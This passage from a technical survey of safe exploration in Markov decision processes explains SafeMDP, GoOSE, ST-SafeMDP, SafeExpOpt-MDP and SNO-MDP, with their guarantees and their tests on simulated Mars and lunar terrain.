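The separation also requires a correct list of edges. If the edge from D to A did not exist, C and D would be traps, the search would send the agent into them, and no measurement of q would reveal the problem beforehand. Random moves cause a related problem because one action may lead to several states, and Shinde and colleagues accept a state only if the way back is guaranteed.

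### When the move is the danger

So far, safety has depended only on where the agent is. For a rover, it often depends on the direction of travel too, since a slope that is too steep to climb may be easy to descend. Turchetta and colleagues handle this with the extra states mentioned in the first section, which they call action-states. Taking action a in s leads to the action-state sₐ, and the only action available in sₐ leads to f(s, a). The agent still ends up in the same place, but q(sₐ) can now describe how safe the move is, with no change to the algorithm.

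In the 2016 tests, the value of a move was the height of the starting square minus the height of the next one, H(s) − H(s′). The threshold was −tan 25°, or about −0.47 metres for squares one metre wide, which is more cautious than the rover's actual limit of 30°. If a square lies 0.6 metres lower than all its neighbours, the rover is allowed to drive in, because that move has a value of 0.6, but not to drive back out, because the value of −0.6 is below the threshold.

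The return operator then keeps the rover out of the hole, so the programmer doesn't need to write a rule about holes. The action-state for driving in is certified, but its only edge leads to the bottom, and every action-state for leaving is unsafe. Neither the bottom nor the action-state for driving in has a certified path back, so neither can join the safe set.

The device would add one action-state for each of the test terrain's 33,220 moves, bringing the total to 41,620 states. The statistical problem does not grow in the same way, because Turchetta and colleagues model the heights with one Gaussian process and derive the prediction for each move from the predicted heights of its two squares.

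The 2016 formula sets no limit on descent, so a ten-metre drop has a value of 10 and counts as safe. For the Mars tests in their 2019 paper, Turchetta and colleagues used the absolute steepness instead, which made a move as safe in one direction as in the other. This is more realistic for cliffs, but it also lets the rover undo every safe move. Such terrain has no traps, so those tests provide little evidence of how well the return check works.

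### Two meanings of "graph"

In all of this work, an edge is a permitted move, but in another branch of Bayesian optimisation on graphs, it means that two nodes are similar. In *Bayesian Optimisation of Functions on Graphs* (2023), Wan, Osselin and colleagues look for the node with the highest or lowest value of an unknown function, for example the first person infected in an epidemic. In one of their tests, each node is a team of people, and an edge connects two teams if they share enough members. The optimiser can assess any team next, however different it is from the last.

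The edges enter the calculation through the kernel. *Graph Random Features for Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025) gives the diffusion kernel as an example:

K = exp(−τΔ).

Here Δ is the graph Laplacian, a matrix with each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for every connected pair. The number τ sets how far similarity spreads along the edges. For two nodes connected only to each other, τ = 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.46 between their values. Nodes with no path between them have zero correlation.

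The method of Wan and colleagues chooses each new query from a neighbourhood of the best node found so far, which limits computation and lets the method work when only part of the graph is known. Although this can look like movement, the method can jump across the graph in a way that a rover cannot. If the search stalls, it restarts from randomly chosen nodes that it has not yet queried, which may be anywhere in the graph.

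Confusing the two meanings would be dangerous. Wan and colleagues use undirected edges, which suit similarity because A is as similar to F as F is to A. If the edges in the seven-state example were undirected, the model would wrongly show that the agent could travel from A to F and return from E to B. The operators are there to prevent both mistakes, but they could not detect them in this model.

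A rover needs to know which squares are similar and which it can drive between, and these can differ. Two squares on either side of a low step are close together, so a reading on one is good evidence about the ground on the other, but the rover may be unable to drive between them. The methods for known graphs therefore take similarity from the kernel or the distance d, and movement from f.

The consequences of an unknown edge also differ between the two cases. In *Global Optimization on Graph-Structured Data via Gaussian Processes with Spectral Representations* (2025), the optimiser starts with an incomplete graph and can use part of its budget to check whether two nodes are connected, which improves its predictions and carries no risk. A rover that doesn't know where a move leads may have to make the move to find out, and that could be unsafe.

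### Planning movement without a safety constraint

Limits on movement can also constrain Bayesian optimisation when nothing is dangerous. *Transition Constrained Bayesian Optimization via Markov Decision Processes* (Folch, Tsay and colleagues, 2024) studies experiments in which the current setting determines which settings may come next. These restrictions are known in advance, as on a known graph. Only the objective has to be learned, since there is no safety function.

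One of their tests simulates a boat looking for the largest source of pollution in Lake Ypacarai. The boat can move only between neighbouring points, has to go around obstacles and must finish each trip at its port. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation picks the most useful next measurement, but a useful point on the far side of the lake may take many moves to reach. The boat also takes measurements on the way, so the planner has to evaluate whole routes.

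The number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length, so Folch and colleagues plan how often the boat should visit each point instead of comparing routes one by one. Their method keeps a list of points that could still be the maximum and chooses visits that reduce the largest uncertainty about the difference in value between any two of them. It solves this planning problem as a series of ordinary MDPs, in which the reward for visiting a point is its current contribution to reducing that uncertainty. It replans after each move. In the lake test, it identified the correct source in about half the runs by the second 50-step trip, while a version based on expected improvement performed poorly for the first few trips.

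The main example is a chemical flow reactor with two settings, the ratio of the ingredients and the time they spend in the reactor. Neither setting may change by more than 0.1 per step, and the time may never decrease during a run, because shortening it means increasing the flow rate, which can make the readings inaccurate. Under the return rule, the reactor could therefore never leave its initial time of zero. The planner can omit the return rule because every run starts again from the beginning and a poor setting wastes only a measurement.

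The obstacles on the lake are closer to the rover's problem, since the boat must not enter them. But their locations are known, so the planner can delete the edges that lead to them before the boat leaves port. The rover has to learn which edges to delete while it is on the terrain.

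## The SafeMDP algorithm, its guarantee and its test on Mars terrain

SafeMDP, the 2016 algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, combines the certification rule and the graph search in one loop, in which the agent calculates, drives, measures and repeats. The loop stops once further measurements could no longer enlarge the safe set by a worthwhile amount.

### One round of the algorithm

SafeMDP takes as input the states, the actions, the transition function f, a kernel, the threshold h, the Lipschitz constant L, the safe seed S₀ and an accuracy ε. It sets the starting intervals as SafeOpt does, then repeats seven steps in each round t.

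1. Find the certified set Zₜ by applying the certification rule from every state in the previous safe set Sₜ₋₁.
2. Keep the certified states that the agent can reach in one move and return from: Sₜ = Zₜ ∩ reach(Sₜ₋₁) ∩ ret\*(Zₜ, Sₜ₋₁).
3. Find the expanders. For each state s in Sₜ, count the states outside Zₜ that would pass the certification rule if q(s) were as high as its upper bound uₜ(s). If the count is at least one, s is an expander.
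4. Choose the expander with the widest interval, uₜ(s) − lₜ(s), as the target.
5. Drive to the target by the shortest path through certified states. Dijkstra's algorithm finds this path by working outwards from the agent's position, always extending the shortest route it has not yet finished.
6. Measure q at the target and update the Gaussian process.
7. Stop if there are no expanders, or if the widest interval among them is at most ε.

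(The published listing puts the stopping test last, but a program has to check that there are any expanders before it can choose one.)

The line of states from the second section, with h = 0 and L = 0.5, illustrates one round. Suppose state 0 is the left-hand end and the rover can move one state in either direction. The bounds are 1.2 and 1.8 at state 0, and −1 and 3 at state 1, which the rover has never visited. State 0 certifies states 1 and 2, but only state 1 is one move away, so the safe set becomes {0, 1}. The rover may enter state 1 despite its lower bound of −1, because the certificate comes from state 0.

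State 0 is still an expander, and so is state 1, because a value of 3 there would certify states 3 to 7. The interval at state 1 is wider (4 against 0.6), so the rover drives there and measures. If this narrows the interval to [1.1, 1.5], state 1 certifies state 3 in the next round, and state 2 joins the safe set.

The count in step 3 includes every uncertified state, whether or not the agent could ever go there. In the seven-state example from the previous section, the agent might therefore take readings to certify X, although no edge leads out of X.

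Step 4 ignores distance, and Turchetta and colleagues accept that this can lead to long drives between measurements. One of their conference reviewers warned that the robot might oscillate between two distant parts of the map. In a region of 1,000 certified states, a single drive can take up to 999 moves, and the rover learns nothing on the way because it takes no readings.

### What the theorem promises

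SafeOpt's guarantee compared the agent's results with the ε-reachable set, the states that an agent could certify if it knew q only to within ε. For SafeMDP, Turchetta and colleagues also require that the agent can reach each state added at a given step in one move and return from it. This procedure gives the set R(ε) and, when ε = 0, R(0), the states that an agent with perfect readings could explore.

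The theorem assumes that L is a correct Lipschitz constant for q, that B is a correct limit on its norm and that the noise never exceeds σ. The seed must meet the conditions from the first section. If β follows the same formula as in SafeOpt, then with probability at least 1 − δ two things hold:

- q(s) ≥ h at every state the agent passes through, including those on the way to a target.
- In some round t₀ no later than t\*, R(ε) ⊆ S ⊆ R(0), where S is the agent's safe set in that round.

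The second statement means that the agent has found everything it could learn to accuracy ε and has included nothing outside the truly safe and reachable states. The deadline t\* is the smallest whole number with

t\* / (β γ) ≥ C · |R(0)| / ε²,

where |R(0)| is the number of states in R(0), C = 8/log(1 + σ⁻²), and the other symbols mean the same as in SafeOpt's bound.

R(ε) can be much smaller than R(0). Suppose the only route between two plains crosses a pass, and the rover could certify the far side of the pass with a margin of only 0.05 even if it knew q exactly. With ε = 0.1, R(ε) ends at the pass, while R(0) also contains the second plain. The theorem still holds if the rover stops at the pass, however large the second plain is.

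The right-hand side of the bound is proportional to the number of states, so doubling the size of the region at least doubles the number of measurements needed. The bound depends on noise through C, which is about 1.7 for σ = 0.1 and 11.5 for σ = 1. Halving ε multiplies the right-hand side by four, but the number of measurements grows by somewhat more because β also increases with t. With the illustrative values from the second section (B = 1, δ = 0.05, σ = 0.1, 100 reachable states and γ held at 10), going from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.05 takes about 4.6 times as many measurements. If γ also grows, the increase is larger.

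On a finite map, some t always satisfies the condition, even though β and γ both increase with t. This is because n states limit γ to roughly n/2 times the logarithm of t, and t grows faster than any power of its logarithm. The deadline may still be extremely late, as the figures for SafeOpt showed. The deadline also counts only measurements, not the driving between them.

### Why the guarantee holds

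The only probabilistic step in the proof is showing that, with β set by the formula, the true q lies within the agent's limits at all states and in all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. The rest follows from this by logic, so the probability of failure is at most δ however long the agent runs.

Safety follows by a short chain of inequalities. If s′ certifies s, then

h ≤ l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≤ q(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≤ q(s).

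The first inequality is the certification rule, the second holds because l is a valid lower limit, and the third is the definition of L. Every certified state is therefore safe. As the previous section explained, a path through certified states connects any two states in the safe set, so the agent never has to cross an uncertified one.

The harder part is to show that exploration doesn't stall. Suppose the safe set has stopped growing. No new expanders can then appear, because upper bounds only fall and the certified set never shrinks. The agent keeps measuring the most uncertain expander, and after n such measurements the widest interval is at most

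√(C β γ / n).

Measuring a very uncertain state yields a lot of information about q, and γ limits how much information the agent can collect. If the widest interval stayed above ε for too long, the agent would exceed that limit. After about Cβγ/ε² measurements, all the intervals at the expanders are therefore no wider than ε.

Suppose that some state s in R(ε) is still missing from the safe set and would be the next to join. Then the safe set contains a state s′ with q(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h. If s had no certificate, s′ would be an expander, because the upper bound of s′ is at least q(s′). The interval of s′ would then be no wider than ε, so its lower bound would be at least q(s′) − ε and s′ would already certify s. The same argument applies to every state on the way back from s, so s passes all the tests and joins the safe set, which contradicts the assumption that the set had stopped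 growing.

The agent therefore gains at least one state in every batch of Cβγ/ε² measurements until it has all of R(ε). It can gain at most |R(0)| states, so the bound is |R(0)| times the batch size. The bound is pessimistic partly because the proof allows a full batch for every state, although one measurement may certify dozens of states on smooth ground.

### The test on Mars terrain

Turchetta and colleagues took the set-up from *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012), which also simulated exploration on Martian terrain. That paper made each state a square 20 metres wide. SafeMDP worked at the full one-metre resolution of the height data, which came from HiRISE, a camera orbiting Mars. The data needed no smoothing because a Gaussian process already allows for noise.

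The rover started on fairly flat ground at the top centre of the 120-by-70-metre map. The hill was in the top right corner and the crater in the bottom right. Setting the threshold at 25° instead of 30° left a margin of about 11 centimetres of height for every metre driven.

The program modelled the heights with a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions than the squared exponential kernel. The length scale was 14.5 metres, the prior standard deviation of the heights was 10 metres, and the noise was 7.5 centimetres. With these settings, the height difference between neighbouring squares has a prior standard deviation of about 0.89 metres, so the model initially predicts that about 30% of all moves are too steep. The rover's caution at the start therefore comes from the model, not from knowledge of the terrain.

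In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area. It covered the safe ground around the crater without trying to drive in. It did not certify some safe moves near the crater because the model had too little data there.

Turchetta and colleagues ran four other strategies on the same terrain, each for 525 rounds or until its first unsafe action.

| Strategy | Safety check | Return check | Result |
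|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | yes | yes | explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| SafeMDP without expanders | yes | yes | stayed safe but explored only a small part |
| Safety without return | yes | no | soon had no safe path to its next target |
| Return without safety | no | yes | crossed the crater's edge and later tried an unsafe move |
| Random moves | no | no | tried an unsafe move after some exploration |

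The strategy without expanders always measured the most uncertain safe move. Many of these readings could not have enlarged the safe set, so the rover learned a lot about ground it could already use.

Under the strategy without a return check, the rover never tried to climb a slope that was too steep, but it got stuck almost at once because nothing prevented it from driving down into a place with no safe way out.

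The strategy without a safety check chose the most uncertain move on the map. It checked for a way back, but f models Mars as flat, with every square connected to every other, so every move passed. The return check has an effect only when combined with the safety estimate.

The random strategy needed no bad luck to fail, since steep slopes are common on this terrain and one attempt is enough.

These results are good evidence that SafeMDP needs all of its parts, but weaker evidence that it is better than other methods, because the four alternatives are mostly SafeMDP with something removed. One reviewer pointed out that the paper claims SafeMDP requires less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's method but contains no experiment comparing the two. The test also covers only one patch of terrain.

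### Where the test departs from the theorem

In the simulation on Mars terrain, Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2 because the value from the formula would have made the rover too cautious to explore. The theorem therefore does not cover the exact algorithm the rover ran. They explain that if the whole run may fail with probability δ, that probability must be divided among all the steps beyond the known safe ground, which leaves little for each step. The fixed β aims for safety in each round separately, which was also Moldovan and Abbeel's aim.

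The paper's formula multiplies the standard deviation by √β, so β = 2 gives limits of about 1.4 standard deviations, although Fiedler and colleagues treat it as 2. If the model is right, a move that only just passes the test has about an 8% chance of being unsafe at 1.4 standard deviations, or 2% at 2. A rover that made one such move in each of 525 rounds would almost certainly fail. Keeping the total risk below 5% would take about 3.7 standard deviations per move. The rover in the test survived, presumably because most of its moves were far from the limit.

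The program also judged safety directly from the Gaussian process and used the Lipschitz constant L only to find expanders. This avoids the question of where L comes from, which one reviewer considered a serious obstacle to using the algorithm in practice. The same reviewer observed that many real hazards, such as hitting an obstacle or reaching the end of a robot arm's range, have no finite L.

Dropping L also meant that certificates could lapse, because the test used each round's limits without intersecting them with the earlier ones. The rover therefore had no guaranteed way back and could have become stuck at the bottom of a slope, though this apparently did not happen on the test terrain.

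Finally, Turchetta and colleagues tuned the kernel settings. They say that this was necessary at one-metre resolution to get both safety and satisfactory exploration, and that a finer map would have allowed more cautious settings. Doubling the length scale from 14.5 to 29 metres would halve the model's initial estimate of the share of moves that are too steep, to about 15%, and the model would certify new ground much more readily. Another reviewer asked how sensitive the rover's safety was to poorly estimated settings, and how anyone could obtain good ones without knowing the terrain. Researchers can try several settings on a recorded map and keep the one that works, but a rover on Mars might be lost the first time a setting is bad.

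The experiment is still a reasonable demonstration that the loop can work with limits far tighter than the theorem requires, but a successful run on one map is weak evidence of how often the tuned version would fail on others.

### When safety changes with time

In SafeMDP, a certificate is permanent because q does not change. A fixed q is reasonable for slopes, but a solar-powered rover near the Moon's poles needs sunlight, and a square that is lit now may be dark in a few hours. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) extends SafeMDP to ST-SafeMDP (for "spatio-temporal"), which uses a safety function q(t, s) that depends on time as well as place.

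The kernel now compares times as well as states, so recent readings count for more than old ones. There are also two Lipschitz constants, Lₛ for distance and Lₜ for time. A state s′ with lower bound l at time τ′ certifies a state s for a later time τ if

l − Lₛ·d(s, s′) − Lₜ·(τ − τ′) ≥ h.

A certificate therefore expires. Suppose l is 0.5 above the threshold at one state, and q can change by up to 0.01 per time step and differ by up to 0.05 between neighbouring squares. That state is then certified as safe for 50 steps and its neighbour for 45. The rover must take new readings to renew the certificates for ground it has already explored.

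The return rule also has to change, because SafeMDP requires a way back to the previous safe set, which may no longer be safe by the time the rover gets there. The rover instead needs to be able to move to a state that will be safe at the next step. This makes the definition circular, because the safe set at time t depends on the safe set at time t + 1, which depends on the set at time t. Wachi and colleagues avoid this by replacing the future safe set with the states they can already certify for time t + 1 from readings up to time t − 1.

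This replacement checks only the next step. The rover needs one move, which may be staying where it is, to a state that will still be safe, whereas SafeMDP checks the entire route back to safe ground. The rover can pass the one-step test several times in a row and still end up with nowhere safe to go if the lit area shrinks around it. Wachi and colleagues claim only to reduce this danger. Their theorem states that the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − δ if the rover chooses it from the safe set, but it does not guarantee that the safe set will always contain a state the rover can reach. They also offer no counterpart to SafeMDP's guarantee of complete exploration, and it is hard to see what that guarantee would mean when the region to be explored keeps changing.

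To reduce its risk of getting stuck, the rover favours places with a high predicted q as well as high uncertainty, since a bright square will probably stay lit for longer. It also takes a reading at every state it enters, which Wachi and colleagues consider more realistic than SafeMDP's readings at targets only. These extra readings are almost essential on changing ground, because conditions can change during a long drive.

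They tested the algorithm on 100 random 20-by-20 grids and on a simulated lunar landscape. The landscape was a square kilometre near the south pole, divided into 10-metre squares, with brightness as the safety function. One of the alternatives ignored time, so it treated old readings as still valid. Another modelled place and time separately, with no term for their interaction.

| | Failures on 100 grids | Truly safe share of states judged safe, grids | Share of safe states found, grids | Unsafe actions, Moon | Share of safe states found, Moon |
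|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-SafeMDP | 0 | 100% | 43% | 0 | 24% |
| Time ignored | 36 | 78% | 28% | 17 | 21% |
| Place and time separate | 25 | 85% | 36% | 14 | 22% |

When the agent ignored time, more than a fifth of the states it judged safe on the grids were unsafe, because it relied on outdated safety judgments. ST-SafeMDP made no such errors, but it identified less than half of the safe states on the grids and about a quarter on the Moon. All three methods found similar shares of the safe states on the Moon, so ST-SafeMDP's advantage there was almost entirely in safety.

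The tests suited the algorithm's assumptions. On the random grids, Wachi and colleagues scaled each change by the same constant Lₜ that they gave to the algorithm. For the Moon, they made 200 time steps by interpolating between five images over about 15 days, which removes any rapid change between images. They again fixed β at 2. They explicitly exclude hazards that appear suddenly from one step to the next, because a certificate that expires protects against these no better than a permanent one.

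## Exploring only as far as the task requires

SafeMDP maps everything the rover can safely reach, but many tasks need much less. On a map of 100 by 100 squares, the shortest route between opposite corners passes through 199 of the 10,000 squares. A rover that only has to make this trip gains nothing from finding the exact edge of the safe ground in a distant valley. Methods that look for a maximum can waste measurements in the same way. Turchetta and colleagues (2019) give an example in which StageOpt keeps measuring near the edge of the safe set, although the maximum is at a point already known to be safe.

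Their alternative is GoOSE (Goal-Oriented Safe Exploration), which tries to enlarge the safe set only when the task calls for a state outside it.

### Target first, safety second

GoOSE is an add-on to an algorithm that ignores safety, such as GP-UCB. The paper calls this algorithm the oracle. The oracle proposes targets, and GoOSE determines whether the agent may go to them.

GoOSE keeps both a pessimistic and an optimistic safe set. For the optimistic set, a state s′ vouches for another state s if

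uₜ(s′) − L·d(s, s′) − ε ≥ h.

Subtracting ε stops the agent from pursuing states it could certify only by learning q more accurately than it intends to. The return check applies to both sets. The algorithm works as follows.

1. The oracle proposes a target from the optimistic set.
2. If the target is in the pessimistic set, the agent goes there, measures the objective and gives the result to the oracle.
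3. If it is not, the agent measures q at a safe state that could help to certify the target, and recalculates both sets.
4. The agent repeats step 3 until the target joins the pessimistic set or drops out of the optimistic set. If it drops out, the oracle proposes another target.

A target that drops out may still be safe. It could be level ground behind a cliff, or ground the agent could certify only by a margin smaller than ε.

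### Choosing the next measurement

In step 3, GoOSE gives every uncertain state a priority. One option is the negative of the shortest-path distance from that state to the target through the optimistic set, which gives the target itself the highest priority, 0. GoOSE works down from the highest priority until it finds a state that some safe state could certify immediately if q at the safe state equalled its upper bound. The agent then measures that safe state. It considers only safe states whose intervals are wider than ε, and if several qualify, it picks the one with the widest interval.

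Suppose the line of states from the earlier examples now extends in both directions from state 0, with h = 0, L = 0.5 and a cost of 1 per move. The safe set runs from −2 to 2, and the target is state 7. The bounds are 0.2 and 2.4 at state −2, and 0.2 and 1.8 at state 2. SafeMDP would send the rover to state −2, because the interval there is wider. GoOSE first checks whether any safe state could certify state 7. State 2 could not, since 1.8 − 2.5 is negative. It could not certify state 6 either, but it could certify state 5, so the rover measures at state 2. If the reading narrows the interval there to [1.2, 1.6], states 3 and 4 join the safe set and the rover continues to the right, without ever measuring how far the safe ground extends to the left.

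The user sets the costs of the moves. The paper suggests assigning a low cost to paths where readings provide a lot of information about the target. It also suggests a low cost for moves between similar states, because each of those states can easily certify the next. If every state has the same priority, GoOSE chooses its measurements as SafeMDP does.

GoOSE also saves measurements by repeating the expansion step described in the third section, so a whole chain of states can join the safe set at once. If the Gaussian process gives a lower bound of 0.6 at every state from 2 to 19, states 3 to 20 all join before the next measurement, while SafeMDP would take a measurement after adding each one.

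### How the optimistic set ends up inside the pessimistic one

GoOSE's theorem makes the same assumptions as SafeMDP's but uses the smaller formula for β, with the factor 4σ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state, and at some point no later than t\*

R(ε) ⊆ optimistic set ⊆ pessimistic set ⊆ R(0).

The condition that defines t\* is the same as for SafeMDP.

The middle part holds once the intervals are narrow enough, even though the optimistic set starts out much larger than the pessimistic one, because the optimistic test subtracts ε from the upper bound. With L = 0.5, h = 0 and ε = 0.2, a state with the interval [0.5, 1.5] allows states up to 2.6 units away to pass the optimistic test, but only those within 1 unit to pass the pessimistic one. Once the interval has narrowed to [0.9, 1.05], the distances are 1.7 and 1.8. In general, if an interval is no wider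 than ε, then l ≥ u − ε, so any state that passes the optimistic test also passes the pessimistic one. When the intervals are this narrow throughout the safe set, the optimistic set contains no states outside the pessimistic one. Every target that the oracle can still propose is then certified, and the agent needs no more safety measurements.

The same inequality implies that the search cannot stall. If the target is in the optimistic set but not yet certified, at least one safe state has an interval wider than ε and can certify a new state.

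The proof works for any priority function because it counts the measurements at each state separately. After a certain number of measurements at one state, the interval there is no wider than ε, and GoOSE never measures that state again. The total number of measurements is at most this number times |R(0)|, whatever their order. A poor priority function can therefore slow the agent down, but cannot endanger it or prevent it from finishing.

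After at most t\* safety measurements, the oracle therefore makes the same proposals as if it had known the safe set from the beginning. If it is proven to find the maximum of any set it searches, it will also find the maximum of the safe set.

In the worst case, GoOSE needs as many measurements as full exploration. If the target is a plateau surrounded by cliffs, the rover may have to measure along the whole foot of the cliffs before the plateau drops out of the optimistic set. The savings depend on the target being reachable or the rover ruling it out quickly.

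The theorem also avoids a separate estimate of L. If the kernel defines the distance between two states as

d(s, s′) = √(k(s, s) − 2k(s, s′) + k(s′, s′)),

then B, the limit on the norm of q, is a valid Lipschitz constant. For two states with a kernel value of 0.9 and k(s, s) = 1, this distance is 0.45, so with B = 1 the values of q differ by at most 0.45. The engineer still has to find B, which Fiedler and colleagues considered the main obstacle.

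### Samples, distance and computing time

Turchetta and colleagues first tested GoOSE on Bayesian optimisation, with GP-UCB as the oracle and the same function as both objective and constraint. On 40 random functions of one variable and 10 of two variables, GoOSE approached the best safely reachable value faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt. Its advantage was larger with two variables, where the safe set has a longer boundary and more measurements can be wasted on it.

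In the other tests, the task was to find a safe route from a start to a goal. The first set used 800 random grids with sides of 20 to 90 squares, where on average about 27% of moves were unsafe. SafeMDP needed about 2.5 times as many samples as GoOSE to find its first route.

The second set used height maps of 16 places on Mars, with 10-metre squares and four pairs of start and goal on each map, for 64 scenarios in total. The researchers fitted the kernel settings for each map to 1,000 noisy readings from random places. On a real mission, these readings might come from satellite images. This is more realistic than tuning the settings until the rover does well, though it requires data from beyond the safe seed.

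They compared GoOSE with SafeMDP and with SafeExpOpt-MDP, an algorithm from *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018). SafeExpOpt-MDP normally maximises reward, so for this test they used a reward that increased as the rover got closer to the goal. The table gives the Mars results as a percentage of SafeMDP's figures.

| Measure | GoOSE | SafeExpOpt-MDP | What a low figure rewards |
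|---|---|---|---|
| Samples before the first route | 30.0% | 38.4% | informative measurements |
| Exploration cost | 12.7% | 0.7% | little travel |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% | simple calculations |

The choice between GoOSE and SafeExpOpt-MDP depends on whether measurements or travel are more limited. GoOSE took about a fifth fewer samples than SafeExpOpt-MDP, but its exploration cost was 18 times as high. It is a good choice if each measurement takes a day and driving is easy, but a poor choice for a rover that covers only a few hundred metres a day. GoOSE picks the most uncertain of the useful states, wherever it is, while SafeExpOpt-MDP moves step by step and takes into account what it gains on the way. Turchetta and colleagues say GoOSE could lower the priority of distant states to reduce travel, but they report no test of this.

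SafeExpOpt-MDP keeps drives short but needs more computing time, because it has to solve two planning problems in every iteration. If each iteration takes one sample, its total computing time to the first route is about twice SafeMDP's, while GoOSE's is about 11% of SafeMDP's. SafeExpOpt-MDP is also not guaranteed to find a route where one exists.

These measures stop at the first route, so they do not cover goals that the rover can never safely reach, where GoOSE should save least. They also do not count unsafe moves. The rover used fixed limits of three standard deviations. The researchers say these limits ensure safety in practice, but the theorem does not cover them.

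### Reward as a second unknown

A route planner needs someone to choose the goal. If the rover has to find the interesting rocks itself, the reward r is a second unknown function, which the rover can predict with a second Gaussian process. It then has to divide its time between learning what is safe, learning what is rewarding and collecting the reward it already knows about, which Wachi and colleagues call a three-way trade-off.

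SafeExpOpt-MDP handles it by sorting states into safe, unsafe and uncertain ones and making two plans. The pessimistic plan treats uncertain states as unsafe, and the optimistic plan treats them as safe. Each plan gives a value to every state the agent could enter next, and the agent chooses the safe state with the highest

pessimistic value + η · (optimistic value − pessimistic value).

The weight η is between 0 and 1, and all the tests in the 2018 paper used 0.5. Suppose one safe neighbour has a pessimistic value of 10 and an optimistic value of 11, and another has 8 and 20. With η at 0.5, their scores are 10.5 and 14, so the agent moves to the second neighbour, although the first is better based on what the agent knows for certain. If the two plans agree, the agent would gain nothing by learning whether the uncertain states are safe, so it collects reward. Both plans also add a bonus for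 states whose reward the agent has rarely measured.

The optimism never affects the agent's safety, because the next state always comes from the certified set. The reward guarantee is weak, though. The theorem shows that the calculated score approaches the same mixture of the true optimistic and pessimistic values, but it gives no useful limit on how long this takes. Even with an accurate score, the agent may not collect close to the largest reward it could safely get, because some states may remain uncertain forever.

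Wachi and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 random 30-by-30 grids, on a small patch of Mars and on a 1.75-kilometre square near Holden Crater, once a candidate landing site for the Mars 2020 rover. In the Mars tests, the rover received a reward of 1 for each step inside a region of scientific interest and no reward elsewhere.

| | Reward, grids | Reward, small patch | Reward, Holden Crater |
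|---|---|---|---|
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.774 | 36 | 67 |
| Moldovan and Abbeel's method | 0.740 | 29 | 45 |
| SafeMDP | 0.701 | 5 | 0 |
| Safety known in advance | 0.841 | 48 | 78 |
| Safety and reward known in advance | 1.000 | 63 | 458 |

SafeMDP did badly in the Mars experiment because it doesn't take reward into account. The lead over Moldovan and Abbeel's method on the grids is small compared with the spread between runs (around 0.2), so it could be due to chance.

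The last two rows show that, near Holden Crater, knowing in advance which squares were safe would have raised the reward only from 67 to 78, while knowing the reward as well would have raised it to 458. The ground around the starting point was safe but had no reward, so the rover wandered at random until it came across the region of interest. Not knowing where the reward was reduced the rover's total far more than caution did. This is partly because the reward was all-or-nothing, so a rover that had seen only zeros had no hint about which way to go.

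### Safety first, then reward

Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the trade-off with two stages, as StageOpt does. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP (for "safe near-optimal"), first expands the safe set as SafeMDP does, while recording the reward. It then fixes the safe set and optimises reward inside it.

In the second stage, the agent uses an upper confidence bound U(s) in place of the unknown reward and solves

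J(s) = max [U(s′) + γ J(s′)],

where the maximum is over the safe states s′ that the agent can reach from s in one move, and γ is the discount factor. This is the Bellman equation, the standard equation for planning in an MDP, and a computer can solve it by standard methods because the transitions are known. The upper bound draws the agent to states with an uncertain reward. If such a state turns out to be dull, its upper bound falls and the agent makes a new plan.

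The safety theorem is almost the same as SafeMDP's, but it multiplies the right-hand side of the condition for t\* by the diameter of the MDP, which is the number of moves on the shortest path between the two states farthest apart. t\* therefore allows time for driving as well as measuring. On a 40-by-30 grid without obstacles, the diameter is 68.

A second theorem covers reward. In all but t\* time steps, the agent's policy falls short of the best safe policy by at most

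V_max · (δ + Σ / r_max), with V_max = r_max / (1 − γ).

Here δ is the accepted probability of a safety failure, r_max is the largest possible reward in one step, and Σ limits the remaining error in the reward predictions. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and an error of 2% of r_max, the shortfall is at most 7% of V_max.

One step in the published proof looks too strong. It applies the limit Σ to every state, but in the first stage the agent chooses its measurements to learn about safety. The reward of a certified state far from every measured state would still be very uncertain. The second stage would probably correct this, since the agent would visit such states for their high upper bounds on reward, but the theorem might then need a later deadline.

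### When to stop mapping

The two-stage version of SNO-MDP does the unnecessary exploration that GoOSE was meant to avoid, because the agent maps the whole safe region before it starts to optimise reward. Wachi and Sui therefore added a test called ES² (early stopping of exploration of safety). The agent plans over the optimistic safe set, assuming the lowest plausible reward for every certified state and the highest for every uncertified one. If this plan never leaves the certified set, no state outside it can be worth visiting, and the first stage ends.

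For example, let γ = 0.9 and suppose the rover can stay on a certified square with a reward of at least 0.8 per step, which is worth at least 8 in total after discounting. An uncertified square might have a reward of 1, but the rover must first cross three uncertified squares with rewards of at most 0.2. Leaving is worth at most 7.83, so the rover can stop mapping in that direction. With only two such squares on the way, leaving could be worth 8.48, so the rover keeps exploring.

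ES² keeps a guarantee of the same form, but with the stopping time in place of t\*. An agent that stops sooner has fewer reward readings, so Σ is larger and the guarantee is weaker.

The test is cautious because it assumes that every uncertain state will prove safe. A more practical version, P-ES², weights each move by the probability that the next state is safe. If the state is unsafe, the plan ends in an imaginary state with no reward. This version loses the guarantee about reward, partly because it applies the probability again at every step, even when the rover stays where it is, and so treats one permanent uncertainty as a series of new risks. A square with a reward of 1 and an 80% chance of being safe should be worth 8, but the formula gives it a value of only 2.9. The agent therefore tends to stop mapping early, though neither version affects safety.

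Over a whole simulated run on a 40-by-30 map of Mars, the rover collected 81% of the reward possible with full knowledge when it used P-ES², 78% with ES² and 49% with neither. SafeExpOpt-MDP reached 59% and SafeMDP 34%. No method took an unsafe action. Without early stopping, the algorithm that the theorem covers thus collected less than SafeExpOpt-MDP, because the theorem does not count the reward missed during the first t\* steps. The test covers only one patch of terrain, so the small difference between the two stopping rules means little.

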